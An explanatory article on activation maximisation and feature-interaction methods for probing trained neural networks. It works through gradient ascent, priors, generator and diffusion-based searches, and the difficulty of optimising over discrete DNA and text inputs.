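# Activation maximisation, sampling and feature-interaction methods for probing trained neural networks

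## What it means to drive a neuron and for features to interact

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, and the network is then a fixed rule that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of DNA, into one or more numbers. Nobody can work out the rule by reading the weights directly, so researchers study it by choosing inputs and measuring what the network computes. Activation maximisation is the search for an input that makes one chosen number in the network as large as possible. Feature-interaction methods test whether two parts of the input have a joint effect on the output that their separate effects do not account for. The two subjects are connected because interacting features can give a single number several separate peaks, and a search may find only one of them.

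The idea of driving a neuron is older than deep learning. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly at edges of a certain orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) presents activation maximisation as the counterpart of that experiment for artificial networks. Here the experimenter has the large advantage of being able to read every neuron and use calculus to work out how to change the image.

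### Units, channels and class scores

A unit, or neuron, is one number that the network computes, either an intermediate value or an output. Its value for a given input is its activation. Many image networks are convolutional, meaning that a layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes one unit at every position. All the units that share a filter form a channel, so a channel detects the same pattern across the image.

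Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer and 256 in each of the next four. It ended in 1,000 outputs, one for each object category in a large image-recognition contest. The output for a class is called the class score, or logit, S_c. Softmax then converts this score to a probability by dividing exp(S_c) by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores.

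Because softmax computes each probability from all the scores, the probability of "dog" can go up because the dog score rose or because every other score fell. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximised the score, and got less distinct pictures when they tried the probability instead. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on images synthesised from a network called GoogLeNet, also reports better pictures from scores but leaves the reason open, since softmax may simply be hard to optimise through. However, Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximises the "hartebeest" score will probably also activate the "impala" unit strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. The probability is therefore the better target for someone who wants to see what sets the hartebeest apart.

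### The gradient with respect to the input

The gradient of a unit with respect to the input is a list of derivatives, one for each number in the input. Each derivative measures how fast the unit's activation changes as that number changes slightly. Backpropagation computes these derivatives, as it does for the weights during training, but here the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

If the class score S_c were linear in the image I, so that S_c = w·I + b, the size of each entry of w would measure the importance of one pixel in every image. A deep network's score is far from linear, but near a particular image I₀ it is approximately linear, with w equal to the derivative of S_c at I₀, which one backward pass through the network computes. Simonyan and colleagues displayed the size of this derivative at each pixel as a saliency map, which shows where small changes to the image would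 move the score most. The basic algorithm of activation maximisation takes repeated small steps along the gradient.

A linear approximation sums the pixels' separate contributions, so the gradient at a single image contains no information about joint effects. Joint effects appear only in how the derivative with respect to one pixel changes when another pixel changes.

### Finding strong inputs or making them

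The simplest way to learn what drives a unit is to run a collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most, often the top nine. This requires no gradients, and the images are real. The collection also contains inputs that activate the unit weakly or moderately. *Feature Visualization* considers this range a big advantage over optimisation, which usually produces a single extreme example.

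An activation is one number for a whole image. Nguyen and colleagues observe that if a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, we cannot tell from the picture whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, makes the same point with a cat and a basketball. More photographs may not help, because objects often appear together. If birds and branches nearly always do, a bird unit and a branch unit would have much the same top nine images. Only an image with one and without the other can distinguish the two units, and the collection may contain few or none.

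Synthesis avoids this ambiguity by starting from noise and changing the pixels to raise the unit's activation. If branches don't affect the activation, the gradient won't push the image towards containing one. The method also works without the training images, which may be unavailable. But an unrestricted search commonly produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly and shows nothing a person can recognise. Researchers therefore add priors, which are rules or models that steer the search towards realistic images. A strong prior can bring the ambiguity back, because a model that has learned from photographs how birds look may well add the branch too.

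### DNA and motifs

Many of the experiments on interaction use DNA, whose letters researchers convert to numbers by one-hot coding. Each letter becomes four numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0: A is (1,0,0,0), C is (0,1,0,0), G is (0,0,1,0) and T is (0,0,0,1). A sequence of length L becomes a table with L rows and four columns. Dubey and Shen (2026), in *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning*, note that an unknown letter can be coded as 0.25 in all four places. The gradient with respect to the table has four entries per position, including entries for the three letters that are absent, but a small step along it produces a table that no longer represents a DNA sequence.

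A motif is a short DNA pattern that a protein recognises. These proteins are mostly transcription factors, which attach to DNA and control whether a cell reads a nearby gene. The public database JASPAR collects their preferences and has 2,633 non-redundant profiles in its core collection (Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues, 2025, *JASPAR 2026*). Each profile is a matrix that tallies how often each letter occurs at each position of the observed binding sites. After the matrix is converted to log-likelihoods, a candidate site's score is the sum of the entries for its letter at each position.

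A convolutional filter sliding along one-hot DNA multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so a channel in the first layer can work as a motif detector. *TIANA*, a network for inferring which transcription factors act together, has known JASPAR motifs loaded into its first layer and frozen. Other networks learn their filters. *Integrating protein and DNA embeddings* uses 320 filters, each 26 letters wide, on an input of 1,000 letters. DNA networks are attractive for studying activation maximisation because a synthesised sequence can be compared with patterns biologists already know, a check that is hardly possible with photographs.

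Adding up the contributions of each position to get a motif score assumes that each position contributes independently of the rest. Ovek Baydar and colleagues list this assumption among the well-known limitations of motif matrices, since interactions between bases, adjacent or distant, can be critical to binding. Dubey and Shen describe the same problem at a larger scale. Two genetic variants may sit in two stretches of regulatory DNA that work together, and a linear model cannot represent any effect of the pair beyond the sum of their separate effects.

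### The mixed difference

To make "beyond what each does alone" exact, take two features a and b, each either absent (0) or present (1), and hold the rest of the input constant. The pairwise interaction is the mixed difference

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The interaction between features a and b, [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)], is the effect of adding a when b is present minus the effect of adding a when b is absent. Swapping a and b does not change it. If f is additive, meaning f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b), the interaction is 0 because every g and h term appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

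The logical functions AND and XOR illustrate what a non-zero value can look like. AND outputs 1 only if both features are present, and XOR outputs 1 only if exactly one is present.

| a | b | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed difference | | 1 | −2 |

In AND, neither feature has any effect by itself. In XOR, each feature raises the output when the other is absent and lowers it when the other is present, so the effect of a, averaged over the two values of b, is zero. A method that scored features one at a time would therefore give both a score of zero. XOR also has two separate best inputs, (1,0) and (0,1), and moving between them one feature at a time requires passing through an output of 0. An additive function cannot have separate peaks like these, because the best setting of a is the same for every value of b.

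The effects of two features can be additive even when one of them is nonlinear. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) gives a table in which the three levels of a first feature produce outputs of 100, 90 and 70, and a second feature adds 20 at each level. The table is additive because the second feature adds the same amount each time, although the steps between the first feature's levels are uneven. The paper then changes the output for the third level with the second feature from 90 to 130. The second feature now adds 20, 20 and 60, so the table is no longer additive, and the mixed difference between the first and last levels is 130 − 70 − 120 + 100 = 40.

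The formula also explains why the effects of the bird and the branch are hard to separate. It requires four measurements, but a collection in which the two always occur together provides only "both" and "neither". The difference between those two is the total effect, and more data of the same kind cannot divide it into the effects of the bird, the branch and their combination. Researchers have to construct the missing inputs and decide what replaces a removed feature. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, replaces removed features with values from randomly drawn training examples and averages the results. When features are correlated, this can create combinations that never occur in reality.

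An interaction value also reduces four outputs to one number, so different relationships between features can produce the same value. Oh gives an example with two features distributed evenly between 0 and 1, each counting as "on" above one half. For the function OR, at an input with both on, the output is 1 with both features kept and 1 with either kept, and it averages 0.75 with both replaced, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. For AND, at an input with the first on and the second off, the same calculation gives 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. In the OR case either feature can substitute for the other, whereas in the AND case the first has no effect because the second is off.

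### The scale of the output

Whether two features interact can depend on which output is measured. For example, suppose a classifier with two possible answers has the logit −3 + 2a + 2b. The features a and b contribute additively to the logit, so they don't interact there. The probability is an S-shaped function of the logit, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), so the effect of changing a on the probability depends on the value of b.

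| a | b | Logit | Probability | Log of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.047 | −3.05 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.269 | −1.31 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.269 | −1.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | −0.31 |
| Mixed difference | | 0 | 0.24 | −0.74 |

The same classifier, on the same four inputs, can show no interaction, a positive one or a negative one, depending on the output scale. On the probability scale, the interaction comes from the shape of the curve, which is flat near the bottom and steep in the middle, so adding the second feature raises the probability more than adding the first. With a constant of −1 instead of −3, the probabilities are 0.269, 0.731, 0.731 and 0.953. Adding the second feature now raises the probability less than adding the first, because the curve flattens again near the top, and the interaction changes from 0.24 to −0.24 although neither feature's weight has changed.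 *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) therefore defines "no interaction" separately for plain differences, log-probabilities and log-odds.

Statisticians met this problem long before neural networks. In a small simulation in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the outcome is the exponential of x₁ + x₂ plus noise. The interaction is significant in a regression on the raw outcome but not in one on its logarithm (coefficient −0.018, p = 0.57). *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if some change of outcome scale eliminates it, and notes that no rescaling can remove an interaction in which an effect changes direction. XOR is an interaction of this kind. Exact AND cannot be removed either, because three of its four cells are equal and remain equal under any increasing rescaling, while the fourth stays above them.

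Current methods measure interactions on different scales. Gao and Sun use the logit or a similar scale, whereas Oh uses the predicted probability for classifiers. The additive classifier in the table would score zero on the first scale but generally not on the second, so an interaction score is hard to interpret unless its scale is given. The logit seems better for studying what the network has combined internally, because it leaves out the curve that every such classifier uses to convert logits to probabilities.

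### One input or the whole function

A mixed difference computed with the rest of the input held at particular values supports a local claim, about that input. A global claim is about the function over all inputs, or over a population of them. Gao and Sun's procedure involves both, because they compute a table of outputs for a pair of features for each row of data, then average the tables over rows and rank the averages.

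Averaging over inputs can hide an interaction whose sign varies. Suppose a third feature c decides the sign, so that f = ab when c is 1 and f = −ab when c is 0. The mixed difference of a and b is then 1 or −1 at every input, but it averages 0 if the two values of c are equally common. A model that Oh trained to predict medical insurance charges showed a similar pattern. The interaction between smoking and the rest of a person's features added an average of 7,198 dollars to the prediction for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and subtracted an average of 8,804 dollars for smokers with a lower index.

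The same distinction applies to pictures. A saliency map is specific to one photograph, while a synthesised image for a class isn't tied to any. Simonyan and colleagues describe the synthesised image as showing the network's notion of the class, but it proves only that at least one input gives a score this high. Very different inputs may score just as high, since a unit can respond to several unrelated patterns.

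All of these claims, local or global, describe the trained network, which may differ from the world that produced the training data. A flexible model fits some noise, so, as Gao and Sun remark, it will have a little interaction between nearly every pair of features. They trained two models on separate portions of French motor insurance records. The second model reproduced 78 per cent of the pattern of the first model's strongest interaction, between vehicle age and brand, but 3 per cent of the pattern of its fifth strongest, between vehicle age and region.

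## Searching for an input that drives a neuron

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave activation maximisation its name and its basic form. A unit in the first layer needs no search. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results, so among all inputs of the same overall size, the one that activates it most has the same pattern as the weights. For a deeper unit, nonlinear layers lie between the weights and the pixels, and the weights no longer form a picture. Erhan and colleagues therefore posed an optimisation problem:

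x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here x is the input, a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and ρ is a constant. The network's weights stay fixed. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The activation a(x) is measured as the sum that enters the unit, before the unit applies its S-shaped function, to avoid the flat ends of that curve.

### The ascent, step by step

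The search starts from a random image, with each pixel drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, and the image moves a short way along it:

x ← x + ε ∂a/∂x,

where ε is the step size. After each step, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image so that its norm equalled the average norm of the training images. They stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. A fixed number of steps or a target activation also works as a stopping rule. They found the step size by trial, and one value suited all the units in a layer.

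A network with two pixels and two hidden units is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose that pixel values are measured from an average grey, so they can be negative, and that

h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), a = 2h₁ + 3h₂.

Doubling both pixels doubles a, so without a limit on the norm the activation has no maximum. We therefore fix the norm at 1. We start from (0.6, 0.8), where both hidden units are active, and use a step size of 0.2. The first pixel raises a by 2 per unit through h₁ and lowers it by 3 per unit through h₂, which gives the −1 in the gradient (−1, 3). The step leads to (0.4, 1.4), whose norm is 1.456, and dividing by that norm gives (0.27, 0.96).

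| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Activation | Gradient at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.80 | (−1, 3) |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 2.61 | (−1, 3) |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 2.95 | (−1, 3) |
| 3 | −0.09 | 1.00 | 3.27 | (−3, 3) |

At the third step x₁ becomes negative and h₁ switches off, which changes the gradient. Further steps lead to (−0.71, 0.71), where the activation is 4.24. The gradient there is parallel to the image, so the rescaling undoes every further step.

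Swapping the two starting values changes the result. At (0.8, 0.6) the second hidden unit is off, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, which is (2, 0). The search moves to (1, 0) and stays there with an activation of 2, less than half the activation reached from the other start. Gradient ascent finds a local maximum but does not show whether a higher one exists.

For this reason Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starts for each unit and kept the image with the highest activation. They were surprised that most starts gave roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. They wrote that they had either been consistently lucky or had found units whose activation had nearly a single peak. Their networks had three hidden layers and were trained on handwritten digits 28 pixels wide or patches of photographs 12 pixels wide, so the finding is mostly of historical interest.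 They also fed each unit's image to the other units, and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for.

### Class score against softmax probability

For an output of a classifier, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score, because the softmax probability can also rise when other scores fall. The derivative of the log-probability shows exactly what the choice changes:

∂ log P_c/∂x = ∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂x.

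The subtracted term is the average of all the class-score gradients, weighted by each class's current probability, so ascent on the log-probability removes from each step whatever would raise the rival classes' scores as much as the target's.

If an image has a hartebeest score and an impala score of 10, and all other classes are negligible, each antelope has a probability of 0.5. Adding a tan hide to the image might raise both scores by 3, which would leave the hartebeest probability at 0.5. Changing the horns might lower the impala score by 3 without affecting the hartebeest score, which would raise the hartebeest probability to 0.95. A search that maximises the hartebeest score would therefore add the hide but not change the horns, while a search that maximises the hartebeest probability would do the reverse.

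Maximising the probability instead of its logarithm has the further disadvantage that the gradient is the expression above multiplied by P_c. In a random image, a class among 1,000 may have a probability near 0.001, which makes the gradient about a thousand times smaller than that of the log-probability. This may partly explain why Simonyan and colleagues got poor pictures when they maximised the probability. Once P_c is close to 1, both gradients shrink towards zero because the two terms in the expression cancel, even if the score could still rise considerably.

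In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) tried maximising the softmax output for classes that look alike. This gave distinct patterns for Indian and African elephants, while maximising the class scores gave almost indistinguishable images. They called the result preliminary and did not publish the softmax images.

### Why an unrestricted search produces noise

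The plain algorithm produces coloured static when applied to the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, an eight-layer image classifier. The network classifies the static as a bell pepper, though no person would. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues uses this example to show why activation alone is a poor guide.

The number of pixels explains much of it. An image for CaffeNet is 227 pixels wide and high with three colours, or 154,587 numbers. Suppose changing any of them by one grey level moves the score by 0.0001 on average. Changing them all by one level, each in the direction that raises the score, then adds about 15 to it. This multiplies by over three million the odds of the class against any other class whose score hasn't changed. The search can therefore reach a very high score through changes that are individually invisible, and nothing makes neighbouring pixels change together. Training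 doesn't prevent this. The training set contains photographs, so the network's response to static doesn't affect its training error.

The same weakness appears when the search starts from a photograph instead of noise. The survey describes an image of a school bus that a network labelled "ostrich" after changes so slight that it still looked like a school bus. Such an image solves the mathematical problem, since it drives the unit, and it matters for security, but it does little to show which features of ordinary images the unit detects. Most later work on activation maximisation has changed the problem so that its solutions are recognisable.

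### Penalties, blur and jitter

The earliest remedies subtract a penalty R from the activation, so that the search maximises a(x) − R(x). Each step moves up the gradient of the activation and down the gradient of the penalty. Simonyan and colleagues used R(x) = λ‖x‖², which discourages extreme pixel values but, unlike the constraint of Erhan and colleagues, does not fix the image's norm. In the two-pixel network, the search from (0.8, 0.6) would again end at (1, 0) with λ = 1, and at (2, 0) with λ = 0.5. Simonyan and colleagues started from a uniform image and added the average of the training images after the search. The resulting pictures often showed several aspects of a class at once.

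A norm penalty does little to suppress static because it ignores how the pixels are arranged. The pixel rows (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) have the same norm. Total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, is 3 for the first row and 1 for the second. Penalising it therefore discourages fine alternation but allows broad areas with a few edges. Blurring the image slightly before each step has a similar effect and doesn't require a formula for R.

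With jitter, the program shifts the image at random by a few pixels before each step, and often rotates or rescales it too. If the image contains stripes one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift swaps light and dark, so gradients that would strengthen the stripes at one shift weaken them at the next. Patterns build up over many steps only if they activate the unit at many positions.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such rules and obtained clearer images than any earlier method. The evidence was the images, as in nearly all work of that period. According to the survey, these rules match only local properties of photographs. An image for "bell pepper" might show scattered pieces of shiny green skin but no whole pepper. The network may have learned only the skin, or it may be easier for a search that changes pixels independently to add another piece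 of skin than to assemble a pepper. Penalties on neighbouring pixels cannot be used to tell which explanation is correct.

### Searching over waves

Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform converts between the pixels and the sizes and positions of those waves. In the Fourier parameterisation, which the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* made popular, the search adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. The search can still produce any image, but this changes how quickly different patterns grow.

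Each wave's amplitude can be written as s·z, where the search adjusts z, and s is a fixed scale that shrinks with frequency, as amplitudes do in photographs. The gradient with respect to z contains a factor of s, and converting the step in z back to an amplitude multiplies it by s again, so the amplitude changes in proportion to s². If s is one over the frequency and the activation is equally sensitive to both waves, a wave with 20 cycles across the image grows a hundred times more slowly than one with 2 cycles. The search therefore usually ends before static forms.

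MACO, a method from 2023, goes further by fixing the amplitude of each wave in the image at its value for a typical photograph. It searches only over phases, which determine where the waves line up to form edges. This excludes all images with an unusual mix of coarse and fine detail.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tested both methods on ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier. They made three images for each ImageNet class by raising the class's score, then checked whether the same network ranked that class first. It did so for 21 per cent of the Fourier images and 29 per cent of the MACO images. For one MACO image of "Maltese dog", the network assigned a probability of 0.41 to "silky terrier" and 0.20 to "coral reef". These failures show that the difference between score and probability matters in practice, since a search can raise the target score but raise others more. The procedure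 may explain some of the failures, because the search scored random crops, typically about a quarter of the image's size, while the test presumably used the whole image.

### Searching the code of a generator

The method of Nguyen and colleagues from 2016, called DGN-AM, confines the search to images that a second network can draw. This second network, the generator G, takes a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, and outputs an image. The search then solves

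y* = arg max a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where y is the code. The gradient passes backwards from the unit to the image and on through the generator to the code, and only the code changes. One number in the code affects many pixels at once, so a single step can alter an object's shape or position, which a search over separate pixels does only with difficulty.

The generator had learned to reverse part of CaffeNet by reconstructing photographs from the activations of one of CaffeNet's late layers, which served as the code. It was trained to match each photograph's pixels and the features that CaffeNet computed from them, and to produce images that another network, trained to tell generated images from real ones, would classify as real. During the search, λ was 0.005, and the program limited each number in the code to a range based on its values for real photographs. The authors found that this limit substantially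 improved the images.

The choice of layer also affected the images. Codes from earlier, convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while codes from a fully connected layer, where every unit depends on the whole image, produced coherent objects. One suggested explanation is that each number in an early code describes one small region, so the search has to build an object without any number that represents its overall arrangement.

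The results were the most lifelike of their time and partly answered the question about the bell pepper. With a generator that could draw whole objects, the search often produced a single, centred object, which the authors took as evidence that the network had learned more than local texture. They had no numerical measure of success, so they tried random settings for the penalty, the step size and the number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They also reported no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable it was, so a clear picture from this method does not necessarily activate the neuron especially strongly.

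Image quality fell when the unit belonged to a different kind of network from the one the generator was trained to invert. Images for GoogLeNet were worse than those for CaffeNet, and images for a 50-layer ResNet were worse still. The generator produced poor images of human and animal faces even for hidden units in CaffeNet.

### Matching the features of real images

VITAL largely replaces maximisation with a search for an image whose internal activations have the same distribution as those of real images. Görgün and colleagues argue that strong activations cause repetitive pictures, since a second copy of a feature often raises the unit's activation further. For a class, the method uses 50 random photographs of that class as references, and for a hidden unit, it uses the image patches that activate the unit most.

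The program compares the new image with the references one channel at a time. It sorts the channel's activations over all positions in each reference image, then averages the sorted lists. Each position in the new image gets the average value of the same rank as its target, so the position with the highest activation gets the highest average. Suppose a channel in the new image has activations 0.2, 3.0, 0.5 and 2.5 at four positions, and the references average 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 2.0 after sorting. The targets are then 0, 2.0, 0.1 and 0.4. The largest error, 2.1, is at the fourth position, where the new image has a second strong response that real images lack. The gradient of the mean squared error, passed back to the pixels, weakens that second response most. Strong responses can occur at different positions than in the references, so the method doesn't simply reproduce a photograph. It still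 uses jitter and mild norm and total-variation penalties.

For hidden units, plain matching can also reproduce features that merely occur alongside the one the unit detects. If a unit detects beaks and most of its reference patches also contain grass, the resulting picture would contain grass. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit's output, and matches the products instead. When Görgün and colleagues applied this weighting to the class "agaric", a mushroom, little of the picture remained except the cap and its colouring. They regard this as a trade-off, because a whole mushroom is easier for people to understand, but the partial picture is closer to what the classifier used.

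The table gives their results for class images on ResNet50. CLIP is a separate model that measures how well an image fits a piece of text. The last column gives how often it chose the right class name from 1,000 options. The row for real images covers only photographs that ResNet50 classified correctly. DeepInversion, an earlier method, also uses feature statistics but raises the class score directly as well.

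| Method | ResNet50 ranks the class first (%) | CLIP ranks the class first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 |
| Real images | – | 69.1 |

DeepInversion has a perfect score in the first column but a low one in the second, which shows that an image can produce the intended response from the network under study without containing a recognisable object. VITAL scores well in both columns and did well on four other architectures, including two transformers. People also found its images easier to interpret, but it still rendered complex scenes, such as an ambulance in a street, poorly.

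To test whether synthetic images activate hidden units, Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic images for 90 units with the 50 real images that activated each unit most. They measured the difference in mean activation, which is positive when the synthetic images activate the unit more strongly. The difference was 0.16 for VITAL, −0.81 for the Fourier method and −0.97 for MACO. The Fourier and MACO images therefore activated the units less, on average, than the real images did, although both methods are designed to maximise activation.

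### Searching for a prompt

Diffusion models draw images from a written description, or prompt, and can produce a far wider range of scenes than the generators of 2016. DiffExplainer, published in 2024, uses one as the prior. It adjusts a soft prompt, a list of numbers that replaces the encoded words, until the resulting images activate the chosen unit. The numbers don't correspond to any words, so the experimenter gets pictures but no readable description.

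Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, changed the method so that the search produces actual words. The prompt is a sentence with blanks, of the form "a picture of a … with … and …". BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, chooses a word for each blank, and Stable Diffusion draws the sentence. The search adjusts only a vector of 768 numbers placed before the sentence, which alters BERT's choices. Choosing a word is all-or-nothing and has no useful gradient, so the method uses an approximation that lets a gradient through. The search maximises either the activation of a hidden unit or the log-probability of a class.

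The gradient was often too weak to be useful after passing back through the classifier, the diffusion model and BERT. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a second objective. For each blank, the program records the word with the best average result so far, and the search also adjusts the vector to make BERT more likely to choose that word. BERT's weights stay fixed. In one run for "patio", the recorded word began as "head" and passed through "book", "tree", "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" before reaching "patio".

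To evaluate each final prompt, they generated 100 images from it and counted how many the classifier assigned to the target class. They tested 30 ImageNet classes. Annotators had judged that the classifier's five most important features belonged to the object for half of these classes, and to something incidental, such as the background, for the other half.

| Prompt | Incidental features | Object features | Mean |
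|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |
| DEXTER without the record of best words | 15.5 | 8.1 | 11.8 |

Prompting the diffusion model with only the class name achieves most of DEXTER's score, because the model can already generate pictures of familiar objects such as a tiger. On average, the search adds almost nothing when the classifier relies on the object, but about 20 points when the classifier relies on the surroundings. Scores vary widely between classes, with standard deviations of 15 to 31 points even for the complete method. Still, the difference in averages is what one would expect if the search had extracted something specific to the classifier. For the five strongest features of "dog sled", the generated pictures contained no sled.

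Carnemolla and colleagues also compared the image quality of older and newer methods, using the probability CLIP assigns to an image matching "Good photo" rather than "Bad photo". The penalties and blur of 2015 scored 0.37, a method based on total variation 0.82, DGN-AM 0.74, DiffExplainer 0.89 and DEXTER 0.94. DGN-AM scored below total variation, although Nguyen and colleagues had judged its images more natural by eye. This measure also favours a generator trained on photographs, whatever the unit responds to, so the scores are poor evidence of what any of the methods reveal about the unit.

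### What comes from the neuron and what from the prior

Görgün and colleagues object that with a generative model it is unclear which parts of a picture are due to the network under study and which to the generator. The mathematics supports this objection. The search maximises a(x) − R(x), so if some aspect of the image, such as the colour of the sky, has no effect on the activation a(x), R(x) alone determines it. With a generator, the sky will look natural because the generator draws natural skies. An image that a strong prior makes realistic in every detail therefore contains many details that the neuron did not determine.

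A prior can also hide what a neuron responds to most strongly. If the generator cannot draw it, the search will return the best available substitute, and nothing in the picture will show that it is a substitute. A prompt of a few words is even more limited in this way than a code of 4,096 numbers, since many textures have no short description. Carnemolla and colleagues asked people to compare images from DiffExplainer and DEXTER with the regions that the classifier had used. People tended to find DiffExplainer's images similar in shape, colour and texture, and DEXTER's similar in meaning.

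The objection is wrong in its strongest form, that the pictures show only the generator. Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and an altered copy of each class. They cut the copied images into quarters and reassembled them in random order for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. They used the same generator throughout, trained on normal photographs. It drew normal objects for the ordinary classes, and objects in pieces, in the wrong colours or with washed-out detail for the altered ones. The neuron therefore determined properties that the generator alone would have made realistic.

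They also investigated why some classes gave only patches of fur or an off-centre bus. Only 2 per cent of the school-bus photographs in the training set showed the whole bus in a standard view, compared with 49 per cent for the brambling, a bird that the generator drew well. They moved the standard views of five such classes into five new classes and trained another network. The same generator then drew a complete bus, with wheels and windows, for the new bus class, so its earlier failure was due to the neuron, not the generator. However, they judged both experiments by eye, and both used networks of the CaffeNet design, for which the generator worked best. For a network of another design, a bad picture could be due to either the neuron or the generator.

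VITAL has no generator, but its reference images also act as a strong prior. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the references, the share of synthesised pictures that CLIP recognised fell from 67 to 47 per cent. ResNet50 still assigned 99.9 per cent of them to the intended class, so its classifications did not reveal how considerably the pictures had changed. High activation is therefore a necessary check on a synthesised input, but it cannot establish that the features a person notices are the ones that matter.

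Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER by starting the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final score was 76.8, against 75.4 from the usual start, so the search recovered. This suggests that a poor first guess from BERT need not spoil the result, but it doesn't test the limits of what Stable Diffusion can draw, which are the same wherever the search begins.

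A more direct approach is to add one feature at a time and measure the effect. Carnemolla and colleagues started with a plain prompt containing the class name and added the visual cues that DEXTER's written reports listed as important for that class. The mean share of images assigned to the class rose from 65 to 81 per cent, with an improvement in 20 of the 30 classes and a decline in 3. For "snorkel", adding young people and sharks raised the share from 41 to 94 per cent. For "puck", adding players and a game of ice hockey raised it from 0 to 79 per cent. The increase for "puck" may have occurred because the classifier depends on the rink and the players, or because Stable Diffusion can't draw a convincing puck without them. Testing the classifier on photographs of pucks lying on a table would distinguish these explanations, because photographs don't depend on the generator.

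## Searching over text and DNA, where inputs are discrete

A small step along the gradient can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it turns a one-hot DNA letter such as C into something like (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0.05), which does not stand for any base. Text has the same problem. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token to a list of numbers called its embedding. A search can adjust these numbers gradually, but Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that nothing meaningful lies between the words "green" and "red", and that the search can end far from the embedding of any token. Replacing the result with the nearest real token may then leave little activation.

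Testing every possible substitution would avoid the problem, but it takes many evaluations of the network. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* notes that a DNA sequence of length L requires 3L evaluations, which is 3,000 for a sequence of 1,000 letters. A prompt of 12 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 600,000 single-token substitutions, and the search would have to test them again after each change. Practical methods therefore use the gradient. Some let each position hold a mixture of symbols during the search and convert it to a single symbol at the end. Others keep real symbols throughout and use the gradient to choose which substitutions to test.

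### Mixtures of letters

Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Motif*, trained networks to predict whether a given transcription factor binds a stretch of 101 letters. To see what a network had learned, they started with all four entries at every position set to 0.25 and used gradient ascent to raise the predicted probability of binding. The objective also includes the squared norm of the input, printed in the paper with a plus sign, which would reward large entries, but Linder and Seelig (2021), in *Fast activation maximization for molecular sequence design*, describe the term as a penalty. After the search, the program clips the entries to between 0 and 1 and converts them to letter probabilities, so the result is a motif matrix rather than a single sequence. The synthesised motifs matched JASPAR's for 36 of the 57 proteins with motifs in that database, but the matching threshold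 was loose, allowing for up to half of the matches to be false.

A year later, *Generating and designing DNA with deep generative models* (2017) put a softmax in front of the network. The search adjusts four unrestricted numbers per position, and the softmax converts them to weights that add up to one. The input is still a mixture, and a network trained only on real letters can respond to mixtures in strange ways. Suppose a unit's activation depends on a single position as follows:

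a = 2p_A + 2p_C + 1.5p_G − |p_A − p_C|,

where p_A is the weight on A, and so on.

| Input | Activation |
|---|---|
| A | 1.0 |
| C | 1.0 |
| G | 1.5 |
| T | 0.0 |
| A quarter of each | 1.375 |
| Half A, half C | 2.0 |

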